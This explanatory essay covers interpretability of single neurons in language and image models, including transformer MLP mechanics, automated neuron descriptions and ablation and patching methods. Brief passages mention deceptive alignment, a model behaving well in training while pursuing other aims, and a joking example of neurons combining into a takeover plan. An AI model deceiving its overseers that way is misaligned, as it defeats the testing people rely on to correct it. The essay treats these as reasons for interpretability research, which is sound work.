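# Why Understanding Individual Neurons Could Matter for Optimising and Controlling Large Neural Networks

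## What a neuron is and the case for understanding neurons one by one

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. Engineers choose the number of neurons and how they connect, but a training procedure sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what any particular neuron will be for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out after training by studying the computation inside the network, not only its behaviour.

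Some people in that field think researchers should study single neurons. If researchers knew what each neuron responds to and how it affects the output, engineers could delete the neurons that do nothing useful, trace a mistake to the neurons behind it, and turn down an unwanted behaviour without retraining the whole system. Others think neurons are the wrong unit to study. Both ideas date back to at least 1986, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). That year, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers described how a network can spread a concept over many units, and Hinton showed that the units of such a network can still carry readable properties of the concept.

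Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy case of the arithmetic. A neuron receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is 0.666. The function they apply, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666 too. A neighbour with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 reaches a total of about −3.02 on the same input, and its activation is zero. In networks that process images, "neuron" usually means a channel: a small filter that slides over the whole picture and produces a map of activations, one for each place. (Some researchers keep the word for a single place in that map.)

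### Inside a transformer layer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model) for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so after the last layer it holds the sum of all the layers' outputs.

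A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP block then processes each position separately through a wide hidden layer, which contains the neurons.

In most recent models the MLP block is gated. Write $x$ for the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step called normalisation. The block computes

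$$h = \mathrm{act}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and act is a smooth relative of ReLU. Neuron $i$ is the $i$-th coordinate of $h$. It has two lists of incoming weights, a gate row $g_i$ and an up row $u_i$, and one list of outgoing weights $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Written out for single neurons, the same computation is

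$$h_i = \mathrm{act}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

So neuron $i$ only adds $h_i$ times its own output vector $d_i$ to the residual stream. Since $d_i$ is fixed after training and only $h_i$ changes with the input, the neuron can push the residual stream along just one line, by varying amounts and in either direction. The direction reverses when $h_i$ is negative, which can happen because $u_i \cdot x$ can be negative while the gate is open. The inputs that make $h_i$ negative may be quite different from those that make it positive, so some researchers describe the two sides separately and call each one a neuron pole. Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate and compute $h = \mathrm{act}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b)$, where $b$ is a constant, so their neurons' activations barely go below zero.

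A neuron's effect on the output is easiest to see at the end of the network, where the model gives every candidate next token a score, called its logit. The logit measures how far the final residual stream points along that token's direction. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and its output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with one token's direction. Ignoring the final normalisation, the neuron adds 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 to that token's logit. Suppose also that the token has only one competitor, whose logit the neuron doesn't change, and leads it by 0.4 without the neuron. The token's probability is then $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 60%. Adding the neuron's contribution widens the lead to 1.0 and raises the probability to 73%.

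This depends on the neuron not changing the rival token's logit. If $d_i$ aligned equally with both tokens' directions, both logits would rise by 0.6 and the odds wouldn't change. A neuron's importance also varies with the input, because its effect on the probability depends on the initial gap between the logits. Adding the same 0.6 to a lead of 5.0 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.6%.

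A neuron in a lower layer also affects the output indirectly, because its contribution forms part of the input to later layers. If neuron $j$ is in a later layer, neuron $i$ shifts the input to $j$'s gate at the same position by $h_i\,(g_j \cdot d_i)$, again ignoring normalisation. The fixed number $g_j \cdot d_i$ acts as a connection strength between the two. Researchers trace such connections to look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Because the number of routes grows quickly, they often use an attribution score instead, which estimates, usually from gradients, how much a neuron contributed to an output.

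### The argument in four premises

None of this mechanics shows that studying neurons is useful. For that one needs something like the following:

1. Much of the network's computation passes through neurons.
2. A neuron's role has a brief description.
3. Someone who knows the role can predict what changing the neuron will do.
4. Such predictions improve optimisation, debugging and control beyond what methods that treat the network as a black box already give.

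Much of a language model's computation passes through its neurons. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons across 48 layers of 6,400 each. The weights into and out of them make up about 980 million of the model's 1.56 billion. Weight counts are only a rough guide to importance, though, and attention does things that neurons don't, such as retrieving a name from earlier in the text. Even a perfect explanation of every neuron would leave that part of the computation unexplained.

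Researchers have disagreed mostly about whether a brief description of a neuron exists. They use the word feature for a property of the input that the network represents, whether with one neuron or with a direction across many. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as the standard example of an image neuron that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. If that explanation is right, we should expect neurons in an efficient network to have mixed meanings, and premise 2 fails for a large share of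 neurons no matter how thoroughly researchers study them.

Even a good description of a neuron still has to support a prediction. The usual check is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, to see what changes. Feucht and Bau describe some encouraging cases from image networks. In a network that classifies scenes, setting a single "snow" unit to zero reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, setting twenty "tree" units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but removing trees took twenty units and some tree pixels remained. The same line of work found that switching on "door" units added doors only where a door made sense, and not in the sky. The label "door" was correct, but it wasn't enough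 to predict the effect of switching the units on, because later layers also affected the output.

The objection from spread functions is that if hundreds of neurons each do a small part of a job, a true description of any one of them gives an engineer little idea of what changing it will do. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a safety version of this worry from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is a joke, but harmless descriptions of individual neurons don't rule out a harmful combination. Premise 2 could therefore be true of every neuron in a model while premise 3 fails for the behaviours people care most about.

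The remaining objection is that, even if all of that is true, understanding neurons may not be worth the trouble. Engineers can already change a model without a theory of its insides. They can rewrite the prompt, train it further on examples of good behaviour, or test it with hostile inputs and patch what breaks. These methods are cheap, and a neuron-level method has to improve on them. The reply is that these black-box methods can miss a particular kind of failure. Barez and colleagues say that training on human feedback and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training while its actual aims are different. Looking inside might catch what testing misses. But they also write that it's unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for such failures, so the weakness of black-box methods doesn't show that neuron-level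 methods would do better.

The three practical uses depend on the four premises to different degrees, which is easy to miss in the general argument. To shrink a model, an engineer only has to know that a neuron contributes little on the inputs that matter, and can then delete its two incoming rows and its outgoing column. It doesn't matter whether the neuron stood for snow or for Bengali, so shrinking hardly depends on premise 2. Debugging depends on it more, since "neuron 4,011 caused the error" isn't much of a diagnosis until somebody can say what neuron 4,011 was responding to. Control by steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, can begin from a measured effect alone. But steering without a description is risky, because the engineer doesn't know what else the neuron does on untested inputs.

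### Who has made the case

Researchers routinely looked at neurons one at a time before anyone organised this into a research programme. By the mid-2010s, Barez and colleagues note, researchers inspecting language networks by hand had found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of the current line, though these were mostly isolated finds.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three general claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They held that both features and circuits can be "rigorously studied and understood". They were then at OpenAI and had spent, by their own account, thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their main example was a family of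 neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. They showed that these neurons respond to curves and worked out from the incoming weights how they detect them. Then they set the weights by hand to follow the same procedure and got units that largely mimicked the originals. This last step matters most for premise 3, because a wrong understanding of the mechanism would probably have produced units that didn't work.

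People who cite *Zoom In* tend to leave out two of its points. Olah and colleagues defined features as directions, meaning combinations of neurons in a layer, and treated the single neuron as just the most convenient case. They also reported polysemantic neurons themselves, as a major problem for their own programme. They pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The essay says rather little about usefulness. It takes the microscope and the birth of cell biology as its model, and proposes the scientific standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens after an edit to its weights. That standard is premise 3 almost word for word, but premise 4 is not really in the essay.

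Two years later, in June 2022, Olah argued for why neurons in particular should matter in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The essay compares a trained network to a compiled computer program whose source code is lost. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, the activations to its memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Nobody can understand a large program by trying every input, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Reverse engineers succeed anyway because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. But they can read the code only if they know what the variables stand for. A line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what x and y are. On this analogy, understanding neurons is, as Olah put it, "arguably" the central task.

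The analogy needs memory to divide into sensible variables. Olah had reason to expect that neurons often provide this division, because the activation function works on each neuron separately, much as a processor works on whole bytes, and this encourages features to line up with neurons. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we describe the same pair using axes turned by 45 degrees, the inputs become √2 and 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Because the result depends on the axes, the neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP block form a preferred set of axes, which Olah calls a "privileged basis". The residual stream has no such basis, since one could turn its axes, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and leave the model's output essentially unchanged.

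Olah acknowledged that many neurons do not have a single readable meaning despite this incentive, and called this a really tricky problem. The following year, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent activations using a few features from a large learned set, and to transcoders, which use such features to approximate a whole MLP block.

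Interest in plain neurons came back in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In* and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Cammarata's four-step argument. First, networks mostly learn by grouping similar things together rather than packing unrelated ones, so nothing blocks ordinary scientific study of them. Second, that study goes better than people expect with modern models and tools. Third,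 each neuron explained makes its neighbours easier to explain. Fourth, this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata labels this step highly speculative.

Of the four premises, that argument mainly supports the one about brief descriptions. The idea that explanations constrain one another also gives some support to the one about prediction. The argument doesn't compare neuron-level methods with methods that need fewer resources. Cammarata has also moved away from thinking of neurons as variables. He now thinks of them "more as control flow", the part of a program that decides which instructions run, and asks what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. If that is right, a description that lists only what makes a neuron fire covers at most half of its role.

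Hopes for interpretability go well beyond what researchers have measured. Dean Ball of OpenAI, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagined that if interpretability were solved, engineers could switch off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, find out exactly why the model did something strange, and watch it in use with something like a near-perfect brain scan. He added that the field is very far from this and that Cammarata may be wrong. Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further and proposes using interpretability to guide training itself, with work on reducing hallucinations as a very early example. Goodfire's optimism should be discounted somewhat, because the company sells interpretability and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

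According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic and its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. thezvi also warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as a before-and-after comparison, because both the model and the standard for counting a neuron as understood changed between the two figures.

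## How to find out what a neuron responds to

Figures such as 1.7% and 90% depend on how researchers arrive at a description of a neuron and how strictly they test it. In the basic procedure, researchers run a large sample of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and rank the excerpts by their highest activation. The top-ranked excerpts are called the neuron's top-activating examples. Someone reads them, writes down what they seem to have in common, and checks that description on text not used to write it. The steps are the same for image networks, with images in place of excerpts.

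In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability lab, did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Their sample combined about a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, to bring out as wide a range of neuron behaviour as possible. They cut the sample into excerpts of at most 95 tokens and divided these into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for the final test. They ranked each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which showed patterns that the positive activations alone would have missed. For example, one neuron's most positive activations were on phrases such as "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and its most negative were on mentions of places around Portland and Seattle.

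Spotting what the examples have in common is harder than it sounds. The examples for neuron 8883 in layer 31 included an American legal notice in capitals, a bug report, a Russian sentence about data sets and an Italian one about black holes. One reasonable description was that the neuron responds to technical information or official documentation. Another was that it responds to word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "stab". On unseen text, the first description scored 0.01 and the second scored 0.86.

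### Letting a model write and score the descriptions

Reading examples by hand is slow. The expert who wrote descriptions for Choi and colleagues spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that rate, describing just one pole of every neuron would take nearly 14 years of full-time work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to read the examples instead. Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* three years later, came up with the idea, and William Saunders devised the scoring.

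"Language models can explain neurons in language models" ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the excerpts that activated it most, as a list of tokens with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then received the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

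Suppose the explanation is "the word *stop*" and the new text is "They won't stop running today". (These numbers are invented, and a real model would probably split "won't" into two tokens.)

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0 |
| won't | 1 | 0 |
| stop | 8 | 10 |
| running | 6 | 0 |
| today | 0 | 0 |

Write $a_t$ for the real activations, whose average is 3, and $p_t$ for the predicted ones, whose average is 2. The correlation is

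$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - 3)(p_t - 2)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - 3)^2 \,\sum_t (p_t - 2)^2}} = \frac{50}{\sqrt{56 \times 80}} \approx 0.75$$

Predicting 10 for "stop" when the real value is 8 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 5 would give the same score. The score is below 1 mostly because of the prediction for "running". If a better explanation led the simulator to predict 7 for that token too, the score would rise to 0.99. So an explanation can completely miss a response three-quarters as strong as the neuron's peak and still score 0.75, which most people would call good.

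Scores on GPT-2 XL were mostly far lower than that. Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The figure of 1.7% uses a lower threshold, which is that the prediction captures at least half of the variation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation captured, so half requires a correlation of about 0.71, while 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

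A low score can mean that no brief description of the neuron exists, or that GPT-4 failed to find it, so these numbers don't measure the share of neurons that have one. OpenAI reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 could not explain, and human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. But according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, scores dropped steeply as the model under study got larger, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped to use the method on the models people worry about.

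### Better describers and easier tests

The Transluce system followed the same steps but changed how most of them were done. Choi and colleagues marked the strongly activating tokens in otherwise normal text instead of listing a number beside every token. This format was easier for the describing model to use. They also had that model write many descriptions and kept the best. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidates for each pole of 2,000 neurons. A simulator picked the best candidate for each pole, and the team trained GPT-4o-mini further on those picks. The trained version then wrote 25 candidates for each pole of every neuron in the model being studied. The simulator was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the team had trained to predict activations, so it took much less compute to run than a large general model.

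Describing all the neurons automatically cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human expert's scored 0.55. The automated description was better for 75 of the 100 neurons.

I wouldn't take 0.61 at face value, though, and neither should anyone comparing it with 0.151.

The two studies used different models and different text. The Transluce simulator had also learned from descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. When Choi and colleagues swapped in a larger Llama model without that training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the absolute score depends on the simulator as well as the neuron. The expert, who was one of the researchers, tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the automated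 method had 25.

The test can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the description "the word *stop*" will predict a high activation on every "stop". Its predictions can still correlate highly with the real activations, because the test text consists largely of top-activating examples, where nearly every "stop" follows one of those words. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, using the random ones to penalise broad descriptions. But five short random excerpts will seldom contain the word "stop", so they probably lower the scores of only very broad descriptions.

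One remedy is to let the describing model run its own experiments. Bau Lab's MAIA, an agent for studying image networks, proposes inputs, looks at the activations they produce, and uses the results to plan further tests. A similar agent for text could try "please stop" and check whether the neuron stays inactive.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Even a precise description of the examples that activate a neuron most may cover little of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 pictures. The 15 pictures that activated a neuron most, the only ones that one well-known description method uses, accounted for 0.258% of its total effect on average. The top tenth of pictures accounted for 31%,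 and the top half for 77%. Strong activations do matter more than weak ones, since the effect per picture was eight to nine times the average for those 15, but 15 pictures are too few to make up much of the total.

A neuron's weaker activations sometimes mean something different from its strongest ones. Neuron 140 in the last block of layers responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different strengths. But neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, and the older methods Oikarinen and Weng compared found only the snow.

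Their repair is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For a picture $x$, the predicted activation is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the picture and $w_i$ is its weight. For neuron 136 the largest terms are 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. If a picture has probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for these, they contribute about 3.0 to the prediction.

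To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng start with a long list of concepts and use either human labels or a separate image-and-text model to judge which concepts each picture contains. They fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training pictures, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Then they build the final description one concept at a time, stopping at ten or when adding another doesn't help enough. Mu and Andreas had earlier combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), but that requires treating a neuron as either on or off, which ignores the difference between strong and weak activations.

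On ResNet-50, the weighted sums reached an average correlation of 0.38, about twice the 0.19 of the best older method. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the classifier still worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. The weighted sums scored 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best older method, so they are still a very poor substitute for the neuron.

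For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activating examples into several groups and describes each one. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) instead uses the neuron's weights, with a method called ROTATE. Each token in the vocabulary gets a score, which is the dot product of the neuron's weights with that token's direction. If a few tokens score far above the rest, the weights probably carry a single concept. Most neurons don't show this pattern, so ROTATE searches for a vector close to the neuron's weights that does, sets aside the tokens it has found, and searches again, up to 50 times. A language model describes each resulting piece, and another combines the descriptions into one for each pole.

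Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with Transluce's on 150 Llama neurons from three layers. A language model judged which description better explained a given activation. On moderately strong examples, those ranked 100 to 500, ROTATE won 63–69% of the comparisons. The judge and the writer of ROTATE's final descriptions were both Gemini models, which might have helped ROTATE. But ROTATE also did better in this range than descriptions that Gemini had written from top examples and vocabulary scores, while the two were nearly tied on the strongest examples. We would expect this if top examples give a narrow picture of what a neuron responds to.

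### How the text sample shapes the description

A description of a neuron can also be wrong because of the text researchers used to produce it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this by accident while studying BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events, mostly starting with a date, and those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Any one of these sets would have convinced most readers that they knew what the neuron responds to.

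To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how it had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of random sets. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four text collections. When the team replaced neurons with random directions in the same space, annotators still found patterns 82% of the time.

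Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic. In another collection, a different cluster of sentences lies furthest along the same direction. People's readiness to see patterns also contributes. Some meanings were consistent, however. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's activation range for 23–30% of word and neuron pairs, and this held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs.

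The comparison with random directions is weaker evidence against MLP neurons being meaningful than people sometimes assume. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, which resemble coordinates of the residual stream. Olah's reason for expecting meaningful axes applies to the hidden layer of an MLP block, not to that output vector. The warning about text samples still applies to MLP neurons, since their top examples also depend on which text somebody chose.

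They advised testing every description on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It also focused on neurons that predict one particular next token, which are less likely to change meaning with context. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. ROTATE avoids part of the problem because it finds its pieces without running any text through the network, although the model that describes them also sees activating examples from the Pile.

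### Descriptions that leave out the effect

Knowing what makes a neuron fire doesn't tell an engineer what will happen if the neuron is switched off. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron that responds to full stops might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or might be counting sentences. "Responds to full stops" is correct in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the GPT-2 XL explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts in their explanations. This is a serious problem for the premise that knowing a neuron's role lets someone predict the effect of changing it.

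One fix that takes little computation is to find which logits the neuron's output vector $d_i$ directly raises and lowers. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to a language model and asked it for a description. They also held a neuron at a high activation on 32 random prompts and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. This takes a little more computation, but it includes effects that pass through later layers.

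Researchers have tested descriptions of neurons against both what activates a neuron and how it affects the model's output. To test the first, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. To test the second, they increased the neuron's activation while the model wrote text, did the same with two other neurons, and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

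Descriptions based on top examples generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. Transluce's descriptions were the best at predicting inputs, as expected from how the team selected them. Combining both kinds usually worked better than using either alone. In one case, the inputs were about business competition and the outputs were about war. Together they suggested phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggested alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025) likewise calls for a description that covers both what triggers a unit and what the unit then does.

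The output test is noisy, and for MLP blocks the judge picked the right text only about 45–50% of the time at best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP block changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes a single unit's effect hard to see. Reading the output vector also works worse in early layers, and it can only express an effect in tokens from the model's vocabulary. A neuron that tracks position in a text, for example, may have no matching tokens.

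## How to measure what a neuron does to the output

To find out what a neuron does, researchers change its activation and run the model again. They first choose a number $m$ that summarises the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If neuron $v$ has activation $v(x)$ on input $x$ and researchers replace it with some value $a$, the neuron's effect is

$$\text{effect} = m(x) - m(x;\ v \leftarrow a)$$

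where the second term is the same measurement with the replacement in place. The result can depend heavily on $a$. Training adjusted the later layers to a network in which this neuron always had some activation, so no value of $a$ simply means "the neuron isn't there".

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation sets $a = 0$, which removes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. Deleting the neuron's weights would have the same effect, so zero ablation is the natural test for shrinking a network. As a measure of what the neuron is for, it assumes that zero is a neutral value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this. If a neuron's activation lies between 1.9 and 2.1 on every input, it carries almost no information about the input, but later layers may depend on its nearly constant contribution. Zeroing it could badly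 hurt performance on every task, which would make the neuron look important for all of them.

In language models, zeroing a component seems to do more damage than replacing it with its average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that with zero ablation, more components had to stay in the model to keep its performance on a task. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component changes the residual stream that relevant components read from. The opposite can happen in image networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing channels in networks trained on small photographs did significantly less damage than replacing them with their averages. One likely reason is that ReLU channels are already zero on many inputs, so later layers often receive that value.

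Mean ablation sets $a$ to the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs. For the neuron that stays near 2, this removes only the variation of about 0.1 in either direction. It works less well for a neuron that is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, because the average is 1, a value the neuron never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) observed that activations often bunch around one value and proposed using that value instead, which would be 0 in this example.

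The choice of reference set also affects the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the set. If every reference sentence is in English, a neuron that detects English has roughly the same activation on all of them, so replacing that activation with its average changes almost nothing. This is useful for someone who is studying a narrow task and wants to ignore general grammar, but it doesn't mean the neuron has no function.

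Resampling ablation replaces $a$ with the neuron's activation on another input, repeats this with many inputs and averages the effects. Every replacement is a value the neuron really takes, which is why *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this method as probably the most principled of the usual options. It can give a different answer from mean ablation because it averages the effects, not the activations. Suppose a later layer reacts only when the activation of the neuron in the last example exceeds 5. Replacing the activation with its average of 1 never triggers the reaction, while resampling triggers it one time in ten.

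A real value has a drawback of its own, since it carries information about the wrong input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that the later layers need, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the deletion tells us how much the component matters. To reduce the spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average:

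$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\text{loss}\big(M(x;\ v \leftarrow a),\ M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, and the loss measures how far the altered output is from it. A random replacement that ignores the input is a mixture of constants, so on average it can't do less damage than the best constant. Zero, mean and resampling ablation all delete the same information as $a^*$, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

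Li and Janson found that ordinary ablations did much more damage than replacing a component's output with the best constant. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the proportions for single neurons may differ. Still, a large drop in performance after an ordinary ablation is weaker evidence of importance than it looks.

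### Patching in the value from another prompt

Activation patching takes the replacement from one carefully chosen prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If $D$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the share of the original behaviour that the copy restores is

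$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the component restores 2/8, or 25%.

Unlike ablation, patching lets the experimenter choose which information changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find the parts of a model that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead find the parts that deal with language. However, the result holds only for the difference between the two prompts. A neuron that represents "this is about a place" has the same activation in both landmark sentences, so patching it will show no effect even if the answer depends on it.

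The direction of the copying also matters. Suppose a later component works only if both A and B have the right values. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong. Copying a corrupted A or B into the clean run breaks the behaviour, so this direction finds both. If the later component needs only one of the two, either clean value restores the behaviour in the corrupted run, and corrupting just one in the clean run doesn't break it. When the model needs two pieces of information together, an unchanged output after patching doesn't show that the relevant information was somewhere else, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says it does.

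Real models contain many cases where any one of several components is enough to do a job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which become active when researchers disable the head that normally does the job. They cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so a simple ablation would show only about 30% of the original head's contribution.

Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In some earlier work, they added random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model looks up facts there. With swapped names, the peak was hardly visible. When they varied the number of restored layers, the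 peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally reaches, so they recommend swapping names. They also recommend measuring logit differences instead of probabilities, because measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer.

### Removing units from an image classifier and an image generator

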